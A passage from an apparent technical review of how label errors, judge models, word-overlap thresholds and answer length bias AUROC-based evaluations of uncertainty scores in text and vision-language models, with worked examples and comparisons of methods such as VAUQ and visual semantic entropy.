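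Nearly all the drop in measured AUROC comes from the 95 answers marked wrong, so a small amount of checking should repair most of it. If someone checks all 95 by hand and corrects their labels, the measured AUROC returns to almost 0.90, although 2.5 wrong answers are still marked right. The check has to include answers with low uncertainty scores, because checking only the suspicious-looking ones would let the score influence the labels used to test it.

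### Errors on objects that are hard to see

The formula gives an average over all the places where a random error could fall, but an actual test has its errors in particular places. In the earlier example of five invented answers, the right ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.83. Mislabelling one right answer as wrong changes the AUROC to 1.00 if that answer scores 0.6, to 0.67 if it scores 0.3, and to 0.50 if it scores 0.1. The mean of these three values is 0.72, which is what the formula gives for α = 1/3 and β = 0.

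Two correctness functions can make the same number of errors of each kind and still distort the AUROC differently, because their errors fall in different parts of the uncertainty ranking. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models that use medical images and health records.

POPE's errors are probably not random in this sense. Its wrong "no" labels involve barely visible objects, and its wrong "yes" labels mostly involve look-alikes. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar pattern across COCO and three other datasets, where the unlabelled objects were mainly small, partly hidden or densely packed. They also tested programs that search for labelling errors, which had done well on artificial errors in earlier tests but struggled with the real ones. This also suggests that real errors differ from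 random flips.

The 1,000-answer example shows which way such errors could push the result. Let b be the chance that a right answer mislabelled as wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a right answer with the correct label. Half of the answers marked wrong are of this kind, so

measured AUROC ≈ (0.90 + b) / 2

If the labelling errors are random, b is 0.5 and the result is 0.70. If the model was unsure about the mislabelled answers, b might be 0.8, which gives 0.85. If it was unusually sure of them, b might be 0.3, which gives 0.60. If b were above 0.9, the wrong labels would make the score look better than it is.

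Wrong labels on POPE could plausibly make an uncertainty score look better or worse than it is. Suppose the annotators overlooked a person behind glass and the model correctly answers "yes". The model is probably less certain than it would be about a person in the foreground, so its answer is marked wrong and has high uncertainty, which makes the score look better. A model may also be quite sure that the parsley on a plate isn't broccoli. If the image is wrongly labeled as containing broccoli, the model's correct "no" is marked wrong despite its low uncertainty, which counts heavily against the score. Wrong "yes" labels are over five times as common as wrong "no" labels, so cases like the parsley could matter more.

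A model can also make the same mistake as the annotators. If it confidently calls a scooter a motorcycle and the annotators did too, its wrong answer is labeled "right", and the test counts the low uncertainty as a success. Random label flips would hide only 5% of the model's mistakes this way. If models and annotators confuse the same objects, the share could be much larger, and the hidden mistakes would be the confident ones, which uncertainty scores are worst at finding. The corrected labels are public, so researchers could find out whether the wrong labels raise or lower the AUROC by computing it for the same scores under both sets of labels.

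### Correctness functions that disagree

For open answers, the errors also depend on which correctness function the researcher chooses. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared several on text-only questions from CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Some were judge models, and others came from two older families, ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with the reference. A threshold, often 0.5, turns this overlap into a label.

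The functions often disagreed, sometimes because of a flaw in the software. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. The standard implementations return zero if the answer or the reference is shorter than that. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", both functions mark the answer wrong. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so the flaw affects many labels, and the errors depend on length instead of being random.

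On CoQA and SQuAD, the ranking of uncertainty scores also depends on whether judge models or word-overlap functions label the answers. Surprisingly, the ranking from the judges was closer to those from BLEU and ROUGE-2, the two functions with the flaw, than to those from the other ROUGE variants.

This lets researchers choose a correctness function after seeing the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues did so deliberately for 14 uncertainty scores. For each score, they searched for the correctness function and settings that ranked it highest, then counted how often it reached the top three. The table compares these results with the average over judge models for six of the scores.

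| Uncertainty score | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (based on the mean log-probability) | 13% | 44% |
| Negative log-probability of the greedy answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| P(true) | 25% | 38% |

The average rise across all 14 scores was 17 percentage points. Some rise is inevitable, because the best of several noisy results is nearly always better than their average. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this in a published comparison. But lowest token probability went from ranking in the top three in one-eighth of tests to half of them, with no change to the score or the answers. A researcher who settles on the correctness function before computing any scores cannot benefit from this, even by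 accident.

Moving the threshold for a correct answer can alone change the ranking of uncertainty methods, as Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) show in one case in *Position*. They call the underlying difficulty the "judge problem", which is that open answers have no objective labels for correctness.

*FUSE* (2026) reports a more reassuring result on images. It tests a new uncertainty method on part of VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The method stayed ahead of its competitors at several thresholds of ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, in order, that the answer and the reference have in common. This is fairly weak evidence of robustness, because VQAv2's reference answers are mostly one or two words long. A short answer either contains the word or doesn't, so many thresholds produce nearly the same labels. A comparison with human labels would be a harder test.

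### Averaging over judges

As a remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges.

1. Several judge models label every answer, with different prompts and random draws. The experiments used versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and two prompts, one asking whether the answer means the same as the reference and the other whether it is correct.
2. A program computes the AUROC of each uncertainty score separately for each judge's labels. The uncertainty scores stay the same.
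3. The final result is the mean of these AUROCs.

Using more than about ten judges brings little further gain. The cost was low, at about $40 for all the judging in the study.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that averaging four judges reduced random variation by about half. Sampling alone explains this reduction, because they drew judges at random from a pool of 14 judge calls, and the mean of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. They also measured variation around the pool's average, not around the result with human labels, so their measurement does not detect errors that all the judges share, such as accepting the same wrong answer.

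Averaging the AUROCs from several judges does not correct the bias towards 0.5 either. If three judges each mislabel a random 5% of the 1,000 answers, the AUROC is about 0.70 with each judge's labels, and so is the mean. Using the majority label for each answer raises the AUROC to about 0.85, because at least two of the three judges are wrong on only 0.7% of the answers. This assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for models trained on similar text.

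Park and colleagues label answers about images by a majority of three votes, all from GPT-5. Voting removes errors that vary from draw to draw, but not a consistent misreading of the reference, which GPT-5 would probably repeat all three times. Hoche and colleagues use Qwen2.5-32B to label the answers that train their encoder and Llama-3.1-70B to label the test answers. If one judge labelled both sets, the encoder could learn that judge's biases and score better on the test by reproducing them.

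Disagreement between judges can also reveal bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Another had the reference answer "(Wild) at", apparently a corruption of "wild cat". A similar search on an image benchmark could find questions whose answer depends on, for example, whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The judges would have to be given the image, because judges given only text would all accept the reference answer.

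Different judge models can also make the same mistake. On COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, most judges ranked the uncertainty scores differently than the exact check did. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, came close to the exact check's ranking. Many different texts can satisfy the same rules, and the judges tended to reject valid texts that did not resemble the reference.

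All of these experiments used text, but some of the results should carry over to images. The formulas apply to any labels. Comparing an answer about a photograph with a written reference is the same task as in a text test, so the choice of judge, prompt and threshold matters in the same way. The sizes of the effects may differ, because image tests have a different mix of errors, including some that don't occur with trivia questions. A reference answer can leave out something plainly visible in the photograph, and a judge that looks at the photograph can misread it. For multiple-choice questions, matching the chosen option leaves little room for disagreement, and most of the remaining errors are in the reference answers.

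### Whether the order of the scores survives

Researchers often care less about the exact AUROC than about which score is best. Random label errors multiply the distance between each score's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, 1 − α − β. As long as α + β is below 1, the score that is best under perfect labels is also best, on average, under noisy ones. Menon and colleagues call AUROC "immune to corruption" for this reason. They also argue that very few other measures have this property, so the result doesn't automatically extend to AUPRC or coverage.

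Label errors do make the order of the scores harder to detect, though. In the 1,000-answer example, they shrink a true AUROC difference of 0.02 (0.90 versus 0.88) to about 0.01. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.03 with or without the label errors, so detecting the halved difference takes roughly four times as many questions.

The argument also applies only to scores tested on the same answers. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.83 on a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.70 on one that is right 95% of the time. Wrong labels lower the measured AUROC more on the more accurate model, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the score works less well on better models.

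Label errors can put two scores in the wrong order even when their results are averaged over models. Suppose score X has a true AUROC of 0.95 on the more accurate of two models and 0.70 on the other, while score Y has 0.80 and 0.82. X has the higher true average, 0.825 against 0.81. With 5% of the labels flipped, the measured averages are 0.69 for X and 0.70 for Y, because the errors lower the measured AUROC much more on the more accurate model.

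Label errors are a greater threat when they are related to the scores. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity between the two tests was strongly biased only when one test tended to make the same errors as the reference and the other did not.

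Something similar could happen on POPE with an uncertainty score computed by blurring the image. Blurring hides small objects first, so the score would probably be high for right answers about objects that the annotators missed. In the 1,000-answer example, a blurring score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.85 if b = 0.8, and 0.70 if b = 0.5.

### A comparison with human labels

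Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested whether uncertainty scores keep the same order when the labels change. Four text models each answered 100 questions from each of three sets, giving twelve combinations of model and question set. The answers were labelled by people and by a range of automatic correctness functions, including exact matching, word overlap, text embeddings and judge models. Ilia and Aziz then computed the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores under each set of labels.

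For each combination, they picked the best and the worst score according to the human labels. The best scores had an average AUROC of 0.78, and the worst had 0.58. The table shows how much the automatic labels changed these values on average, with the correctness functions grouped by their F1 against the human labels.

| Correctness function | Change for the best score | Change for the worst score |
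|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bad (below 0.3) | −0.12 | +0.12 |

With the bad functions, the uncertainty scores that ranked last under human labels had a higher average AUROC (0.70) than those that ranked first (0.65). Random label errors cannot raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5, though they would explain why the best scores lose most, since those have the furthest to fall. Chance may account for part of the pattern, because with 100 answers the first-ranked score's AUROC under human labels is probably a little too high and the last-ranked score's a little too low.

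Chance can't explain the largest changes. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the entropy over whole answers ranked last under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the bad labeling functions, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and it usually ranked first. Those functions must have marked high-entropy answers as wrong. Answer length is one possible link between high entropy and being marked wrong.

A high F1 does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Among correctness functions with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9, some closely reproduced the ranking of uncertainty scores obtained with human labels, and others did not. F1 reflects the number of errors but not the uncertainty scores of the mislabelled answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend having people label a sample of the answers and comparing the ranking of the scores under both sets of labels. In their survey of 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation,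 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those had checked them against human labels.

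## Answer length as a hidden cause of agreement

In Ilia and Aziz's comparison, one uncertainty score came last under human labels but usually first under bad automatic ones. This reversal requires a shared bias, meaning a property that affects both the score and the errors in the labels. The best-studied example is answer length.

### How length enters twice

In a simple example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

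Sequence probability falls with every added token, so a full sentence containing the date "1813" gets a higher uncertainty score than "1813" alone, even though the model's confidence in the date may be the same.

The label can depend on length too. For ROUGE-L, the longest shared sequence here is one word:

precision = shared words / words in the answer = 1/12

recall = shared words / words in the reference = 1/1

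F1 = 0.15

Researchers usually count an answer as right if its F1 is at least 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct reply about the novel is labeled "wrong". Because the reply also has a high uncertainty score, the test counts the result as a success for the score. With a one-word reference, a threshold of 0.3 rejects every answer longer than five words.

If the correctness function depends on answer length, a useless uncertainty score can look as good as a perfect one. Suppose a model gives 20 short answers and 20 long ones, and half of each are right. A score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the correctness function marks every long answer wrong, only the ten correct short answers keep the label "right", and the measured AUROC is 0.83. A perfect score, which is 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, also gets 0.83, because ten of its low values now belong to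 answers marked wrong. Random label errors could not produce this result, since they leave a useless score at 0.5.

The same bias can hurt some scores. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how scores change with answer length when Llama 3.1 8B translates, summarizes and solves maths problems. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length. Mean token entropy and perplexity mostly fell, although both are averaged over tokens to remove the effect of length. Labels that penalize long answers would therefore make sequence probability look better than it is and the other two look worse.

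### What happens when judges replace word overlap

Santilli and colleagues worked out when label errors bias the AUROC. The AUROC comes out too high if a correctness function tends to accept wrong answers that the model is confident about and reject right ones that it is unsure of, and too low if the function tends to make the opposite errors. The size of this bias differs between uncertainty scores, so their ranking can change. Because the score and the label are computed separately, their errors can only be related through something in the question or the answer. Answer length could link them, as could unusual words, which can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

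They then tested whether this happens in practice.

1. Four text models with about seven billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, each in one brief but complete sentence.
2. The researchers computed eight uncertainty scores, and also used the length of the answer, in tokens or characters, as a baseline.
3. Seven correctness functions labelled the same answers. Some measured word overlap, some compared text embeddings, and others were judge models.
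4. For 450 answers, four people each decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

The length baselines were competitive with real uncertainty scores under most of the overlap and embedding labels, but ranked last under labels from judge models. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) also changed rank. The judge models agreed best with the human labels, so the length baselines' drop in rank is good evidence that the other labels had favoured them.

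The instruction to write a full sentence probably made the problem worse, because the reference answers are usually much shorter than a sentence. ROUGE-L recall avoids the penalty, as the 1813 example shows. But it would also give a perfect score to "1811, 1812 or 1813", and in the human check it was less accurate than the judges.

All 450 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompted judge was a larger model from the same series. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human judgments again before using it on a new task. This matters for image descriptions because a judge could have its own length bias, possibly opposite to ROUGE's.

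### The fall from 0.852 to 0.584

*The Illusion of Progress* labels answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in two ways, with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini, and compares the results. Its best-known result is that the performance of one uncertainty score, perplexity, drops by 45.9% when the GPT-4o-mini labels replace the ROUGE-L labels. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31.5% when stated the usual way, as a share of the original figure. The 45.9% comes from dividing by the lower figure instead. Relative to chance, the fall is larger than either percentage, since perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over 0.5.

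The table shows the AUROC for the same model and dataset, Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Length is the best of these four with ROUGE labels, and semantic entropy is the worst. With judge labels, semantic entropy is the best.

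This is an extreme case. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and the judge marked 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets was almost the same with ROUGE (0.715) as with the judge (0.725). Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt also narrowed the gap for Mistral on NQ-Open to 0.804 against 0.632.

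The perplexity AUROC of 0.852 is odd for another reason. In the paper, Mistral's perplexity falls as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.42), so labels that penalize long answers should have lowered its AUROC, perhaps below 0.5. Yet no AUROC in the paper is below 0.5, even for scores that fall with length. One explanation is that the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels. In that case, the 0.852 would mean that low perplexity predicted the label "wrong", whereas an uncertainty score normally treats high perplexity as a sign of error.

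In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the length of Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, without adding or removing facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The longer answers were easier to tell apart from the few short ones labeled correct under ROUGE.

Both studies use only text questions, but ROUGE is calculated the same way for answers about images. Any image benchmark with short references and a ROUGE threshold therefore has the same weakness, including the VQAv2 questions used to test FUSE. The risk is much smaller for POPE, where a program only checks the reply for "yes" or "no".

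### Degraded photographs and refusals

The main evidence from images comes from *VLM-UQBench*, whose labels identify uncertain inputs rather than wrong answers. Besides computer-generated scenes, it includes photographs taken by blind people, with their questions about them. Annotators marked which photographs were of poor quality, and the benchmark tests whether an uncertainty score is higher for 150 degraded photographs than for 150 clean ones, although a model can still answer correctly about a degraded photograph or wrongly about a clean one.

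The researchers also ranked the photographs by the number of words in the model's answer. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the nine models and the share of degraded photographs about which each model refused to answer. The refusal rate for clean photographs was at most 3%.

| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score after length control | Refusals, degraded photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
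| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 19% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8% |

To control for length, the researchers computed each AUROC in two ways and kept the lower value. The first compares answers only with others of the same length. The second fits the trend between length and score on the clean photographs, then subtracts it from every score. The column gives the best of four scores based on sampled answers.

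Answer length beats semantic entropy on three models, all of which refuse often. A refusal, such as a sentence explaining that a picture is too blurred to read, is usually longer than an answer that names a product. On InternVL3.5-8B, which seldom refuses, length is no better than chance and the uncertainty scores work well without it. But refusals don't explain everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash refuses more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its semantic entropy still beats length.

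Unlike with ROUGE, the length of an answer could not have influenced these labels, because the people who assessed the photographs never saw the models' answers. Bad photographs did lead to longer answers, and a refusal expresses uncertainty in words, but the user can already read the refusal. Adding an uncertainty score to a classifier based on length raised the AUROC by only 0.01 on Gemma 4 12B and lowered it by 0.01 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

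The 0.51 figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on how the researchers control for length. It rises to 0.66 if they use the length of the full answer instead of the first 20 tokens, and to 0.73 if they keep only lengths that occur at least five times in each group.

The 20-token limit also makes answer length hard to interpret. About 95% of Gemma's answers to degraded photographs reach the limit, and the word counts of those answers differ only because some words take more tokens than others. Refusals consist mostly of common words, which often take one token each, while brand names and codes take several. The length baseline may therefore partly detect the words used in refusals.

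A test with a changed prompt supports the link with refusals. The researchers added the instruction "Answer with a short phrase" and retested four models. The share of degraded photographs with a refusal fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. For Gemma, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.87 to 0.82, while that of the best uncertainty score rose from 0.77 to 0.88. However, on all four models, the best score became 0.06 to 0.07 worse at detecting questions that the image does not settle.

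P(true), which comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true, changed most. For Gemma on degraded photographs, its AUROC rose from 0.29 to 0.79. It was probably low at first because answers like "the image is too blurry to read" are true and the model rated them as true. P(true) therefore gave low uncertainty to exactly the photographs labelled uncertain. If the labels instead marked wrong answers, and a justified refusal counted as right, this low uncertainty would be correct.

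Length matters less in the part of the benchmark that compares invalid or subjective questions with clean ones. With length controlled for, the best score still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.85 on each of the nine models.

### When longer answers really are worse

Even when every label is correct, an uncertainty score can do well just by tracking length if each text has only one label. In the earlier example, where each claim has a 10% chance of being false, 27% of reports with three claims and 65% of those with ten contain an error. If a model writes equal numbers of each, length alone predicts which reports contain an error with an AUROC of 0.69, even though the claims in the long reports are just as reliable. Labelling each claim separately removes this advantage.

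*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) found that longer outputs from vision-language models generally contained more hallucinations, but that further training weakened the link. After this training, a model based on LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than it previously had at 40%.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. Three models described 500 COCO photographs, and hallucinated objects became more frequent towards the end of the descriptions. The researchers then cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In a separate test, they put two sentences about the picture in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier. The researchers propose that a model runs out of things it can recognize and fills the rest of the description with plausible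 ones. Length would then be a sign of the problem rather than the cause, and an unreliable sign when the picture contains little to describe.

For text models, the usefulness of answer length as an uncertainty score depends on the task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an AUROC for length of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended competition mathematics, where harder problems lead to longer answers, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The paper responds to the objection from Santilli and colleagues by arguing that a shared bias might inflate some of the multiple-choice results but not the open-ended ones. *Pinocchio* (2026) found length only weakly predictive on its own benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.566. Vashurin and colleagues found that as length increased, accuracy fell on maths problems and barely changed in translation, while the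 quality of summaries rose slightly.

Answer length also remained somewhat predictive of hallucination in *The Illusion of Progress* once the labels came from the judge. With example answers in the prompt, length had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73. Refusals could explain part of this, because the paper counts any answer the judge marks as a refusal as a hallucination, and Llama refused about a fifth of the questions on two datasets. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions on TriviaQA, too few to explain length's AUROC of 0.73 there, which was close to semantic entropy's 0.77.

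### What a length-only baseline can settle

Computing the AUROC of answer length takes almost no computation, since the answers and labels already exist. If length does as well as an uncertainty score, the test has not shown that the score is worth its extra computation. If length is at chance, as it is for InternVL3.5-8B, a simple tendency to rate longer or shorter answers as more uncertain cannot explain the score's result.

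Answer length can have a high AUROC because the labels are biased against long answers or because long answers are actually worse. Changing the labels helps to separate these explanations. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of length fell from 0.934 to 0.634 when a judge replaced ROUGE, so most of its apparent success came from the ROUGE labels. The remaining 0.134 above chance could mean that long answers are worse, or it could come from a bias that the judge also has. Human labels on a sample of short and long answers would help to determine which.

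Researchers can then test how much a score adds to what length already predicts. *UMAS* (2026), which tests a score for systems of several text models, sorts the questions into four groups by answer length and computes the AUROC within each group. This lowered the AUROC of length alone from 0.663 to 0.560 and that of the new score from 0.745 to 0.693. In *U-Space* (2026), length had an AUROC of 0.686 on text questions, one point below the strongest existing score. Controlling for length reduced length's AUROC to 0.524 but the new score's by only 1.8 points. Both new scores therefore seem to measure something besides length.

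A signal that seems unrelated to length can still fail this check. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's answers to maths problems. Removing the effect of length lowered the count's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, because longer answers contained more of these words.

Grouping answers by length does not fully control for length because answers in the same group still differ in length. This is probably why length still scored above chance in *UMAS*. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses five length groups and warns that they do not isolate a causal effect. On one of its datasets, 99.45% of one model's valid answers stopped at the 256-token limit, so their lengths varied too little for the comparison.

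Vashurin and colleagues instead fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length and subtract the prediction. If quality also changes with length, they fit a second line to the quality labels and use it to restore that part of the trend:

corrected score = score − score predicted from length − quality predicted from length

The second line is only as reliable as the labels it is based on. If ROUGE F1 is the measure of quality, its penalty on long answers would appear in the line as a real fall in quality, which would put the length bias back into the score.

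Removing every effect of length can also discard useful information. Suppose hard questions get long answers that are mostly wrong, easy questions get short answers that are mostly right, and an uncertainty score responds only to difficulty. Among answers of the same length, the score cannot distinguish right from wrong, so its length-controlled AUROC is 0.5. The score and the word count would both still help someone decide which answers to check.

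## Confident errors and tests with other labels

A wrong answer can have a low uncertainty score because the model gave it a high probability, even when every label is right and answer length plays no part. Suppose a photograph shows footballers kicking a watermelon, and the question is what they are kicking. The wording suggests "ball", so a model might give that answer a probability of 0.98 from the text alone, and the picture might lower this only to 0.95 (invented numbers). The token entropy is then 0.20. About 60% of the time, ten sampled answers will all be "ball", which makes the semantic entropy zero.

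Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten would not help much, because they would all come from the same distribution. Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy shows whether the answer came from the image or from the language prior.

### The same question with ordinary and unusual pictures

The ViLP benchmark contains many such cases. It has 300 questions, each with three images. For one image, the question's wording suggests the right answer. The other two are counterfactual images that show something unusual, and a model has to use the visual information in them to answer correctly.

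Park and colleagues used 600 of these image-question pairs in a pilot study for their own score, VAUQ. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered each question with its ordinary image and with a counterfactual one. They tested mean token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy and EigenScore, and all four did much worse on the counterfactual images. Entropy's performance fell by 40.9% and EigenScore's by 26.0%.

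These percentages appear to be relative to the result on ordinary images. Elsewhere, the paper reports that entropy has an AUROC of 0.83 on ordinary images and 0.48 on counterfactual ones, a fall of 35 points, or 42%. An AUROC of 0.48 is no better than chance, so entropy was useless on the images where a warning would have mattered most. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.45.

### How VAUQ measures reliance on the image

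VAUQ tests whether the model becomes less certain when it can no longer use the most relevant part of the picture.

1. The model answers the question, and a program computes the mean token entropy of the answer, H.
2. The program adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each patch of the image. It uses only the middle and later layers (10 to 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), where attention matches the relevant regions best.
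3. It selects the K% of patches with the most attention and blocks the model's access to them. The pixels stay the same.
4. It runs the same answer through the model again and computes the new entropy, H_masked.
5. It combines the two values, where α sets the weight of the image:

   VAUQ = H − α (H_masked − H)

For example, two answers might both have an entropy of 0.20, with α = 0.6. If blocking the patches raises the first answer's entropy to 0.90, its score is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. If the second answer's entropy rises only to 0.25, its score is 0.17. The second answer gets the higher uncertainty score because it barely depended on the picture, like "ball" in the football example.

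GPT-5 produced the correctness labels for three of the four benchmarks. It received the reference answer and the model's answer but not the question or the image, so it might have had to guess, for example, whether "the left one" and "the red cup" meant the same thing. For CVBench, the multiple-choice benchmark, a program checked whether the model's answer exactly matched the reference.

VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its largest lead was on ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it scored 0.77 and semantic entropy scored 0.64. VL-Uncertainty beat it on MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.823 against 0.815) and on ViLP with InternVL3.5-8B (0.674 against 0.652). Both losses could be due to chance, since MM-Vet has 218 questions and ViLP has 600. So could VAUQ's narrowest leads, two of which were only 0.001. On ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per question,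 compared with 7 seconds for semantic entropy.

The results for the two parts of the formula on ViLP are more informative than the overall ranking. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of image.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary | LLaVA-1.5-7B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Change after masking alone | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
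| VAUQ | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On counterfactual images, the change after masking works better alone than combined with entropy. A user who knew that an image was unusual would do best to ignore the entropy, but would also have little need for the score.

The best weight for the image term, α, also varies. Park and colleagues chose α and K on validation data for each model and benchmark, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B α ranged from 0.1 on MM-Vet to 2.0 on CVBench. The image term has little weight at 0.1, and their main comparison leaves out plain entropy, so it doesn't show how much the term added on MM-Vet. The settings seem to transfer fairly well. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC on CVBench was 72.3% with the settings chosen for MM-Vet and 73.2% with those chosen for CVBench.

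*VLM-UQBench* compares VAUQ with plain entropy and with a version of VAUQ that blocks random patches, though its labels mark poor photographs instead of wrong answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.80 for VAUQ, 0.78 for entropy and 0.75 for the random version. With Gemma 4 12B, the values were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.85. Masking helped much more with Gemma, but there the choice of patches made little difference.

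### Adding noise to the image

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, looked inside the model for the cause of low semantic entropy. They took counterfactual ViLP images that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and converted the final vector of each visual token into a probability distribution over words. The lower the average entropy of these distributions, the more definite the model's reading of the picture. Among the wrong answers, semantic entropy was high only when the reading was indefinite, because repeated answers agreed when it was definite.

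Their remedy is to vary the picture slightly. A program makes ten copies of the image with a small, fixed amount of random noise, and the model answers the unchanged question once for each copy. The program groups the answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group. The score is

VSE = Σ w_k w_j d(p_k, p_j), summed over all pairs of different groups k and j

where w is a group's share of the answers and d the distance in meaning between the typical answers p. In one of their examples, a model calls a bag a "pouch" every time until the noise brings out "bag" and "pocket" as well. If six answers were "pouch" and four were "bag", at a distance of 0.5, the score would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24.

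On ViLP with Qwen2.5-VL, visual semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.535 for ordinary semantic entropy. With Gemma 3, the gain was smaller, from 0.660 to 0.665. On the misleading pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased*, visual semantic entropy reached 0.826 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.776 with Gemma 3, compared with 0.728 and 0.700 for ordinary semantic entropy. Most of the gain seems to come from adding noise. On A-OKVQA with Qwen2.5-VL, noise raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761, and the new way of comparing groups raised it further to 0.783.

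Experiments by Ta and colleagues on ViLP show that their score detects more of the errors on unusual images. They describe these images as visually ambiguous and conclude that the score captures this ambiguity. But the labels mark wrong answers, not ambiguous pictures, and an unusual picture, such as one of footballers kicking a watermelon, can be clear. They also found that adding noise to the objects named in the question or answer gave a higher AUROC (0.791) than adding noise elsewhere (0.752), which suggests that the score responds to relevant content.

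The two papers report similar results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViLP. Semantic entropy is near chance in both (0.52 and 0.54), and the image-based scores do moderately better (0.64 for VAUQ and 0.65 for visual semantic entropy). The papers used different subsets and labels, so these figures don't show which of the two new scores is better.

### When agreement means that the answer is right

Noise or blur might alter what a photograph shows, so a changed answer is not always a sign of uncertainty. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) avoids this problem by using charts. A program draws the same data in eight styles, which vary in features such as plotting software, colours and fonts, and computes the right answer from the data. Agreement is the share of the model's eight answers that match the most common one or, for numerical answers, are close to the median.

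They prove when high agreement guarantees a right answer. Let p be the probability of the right answer over all styles, and β the probability of the most common wrong one. Suppose the wrong answers are spread out enough that

β ≤ (1 − p) / L

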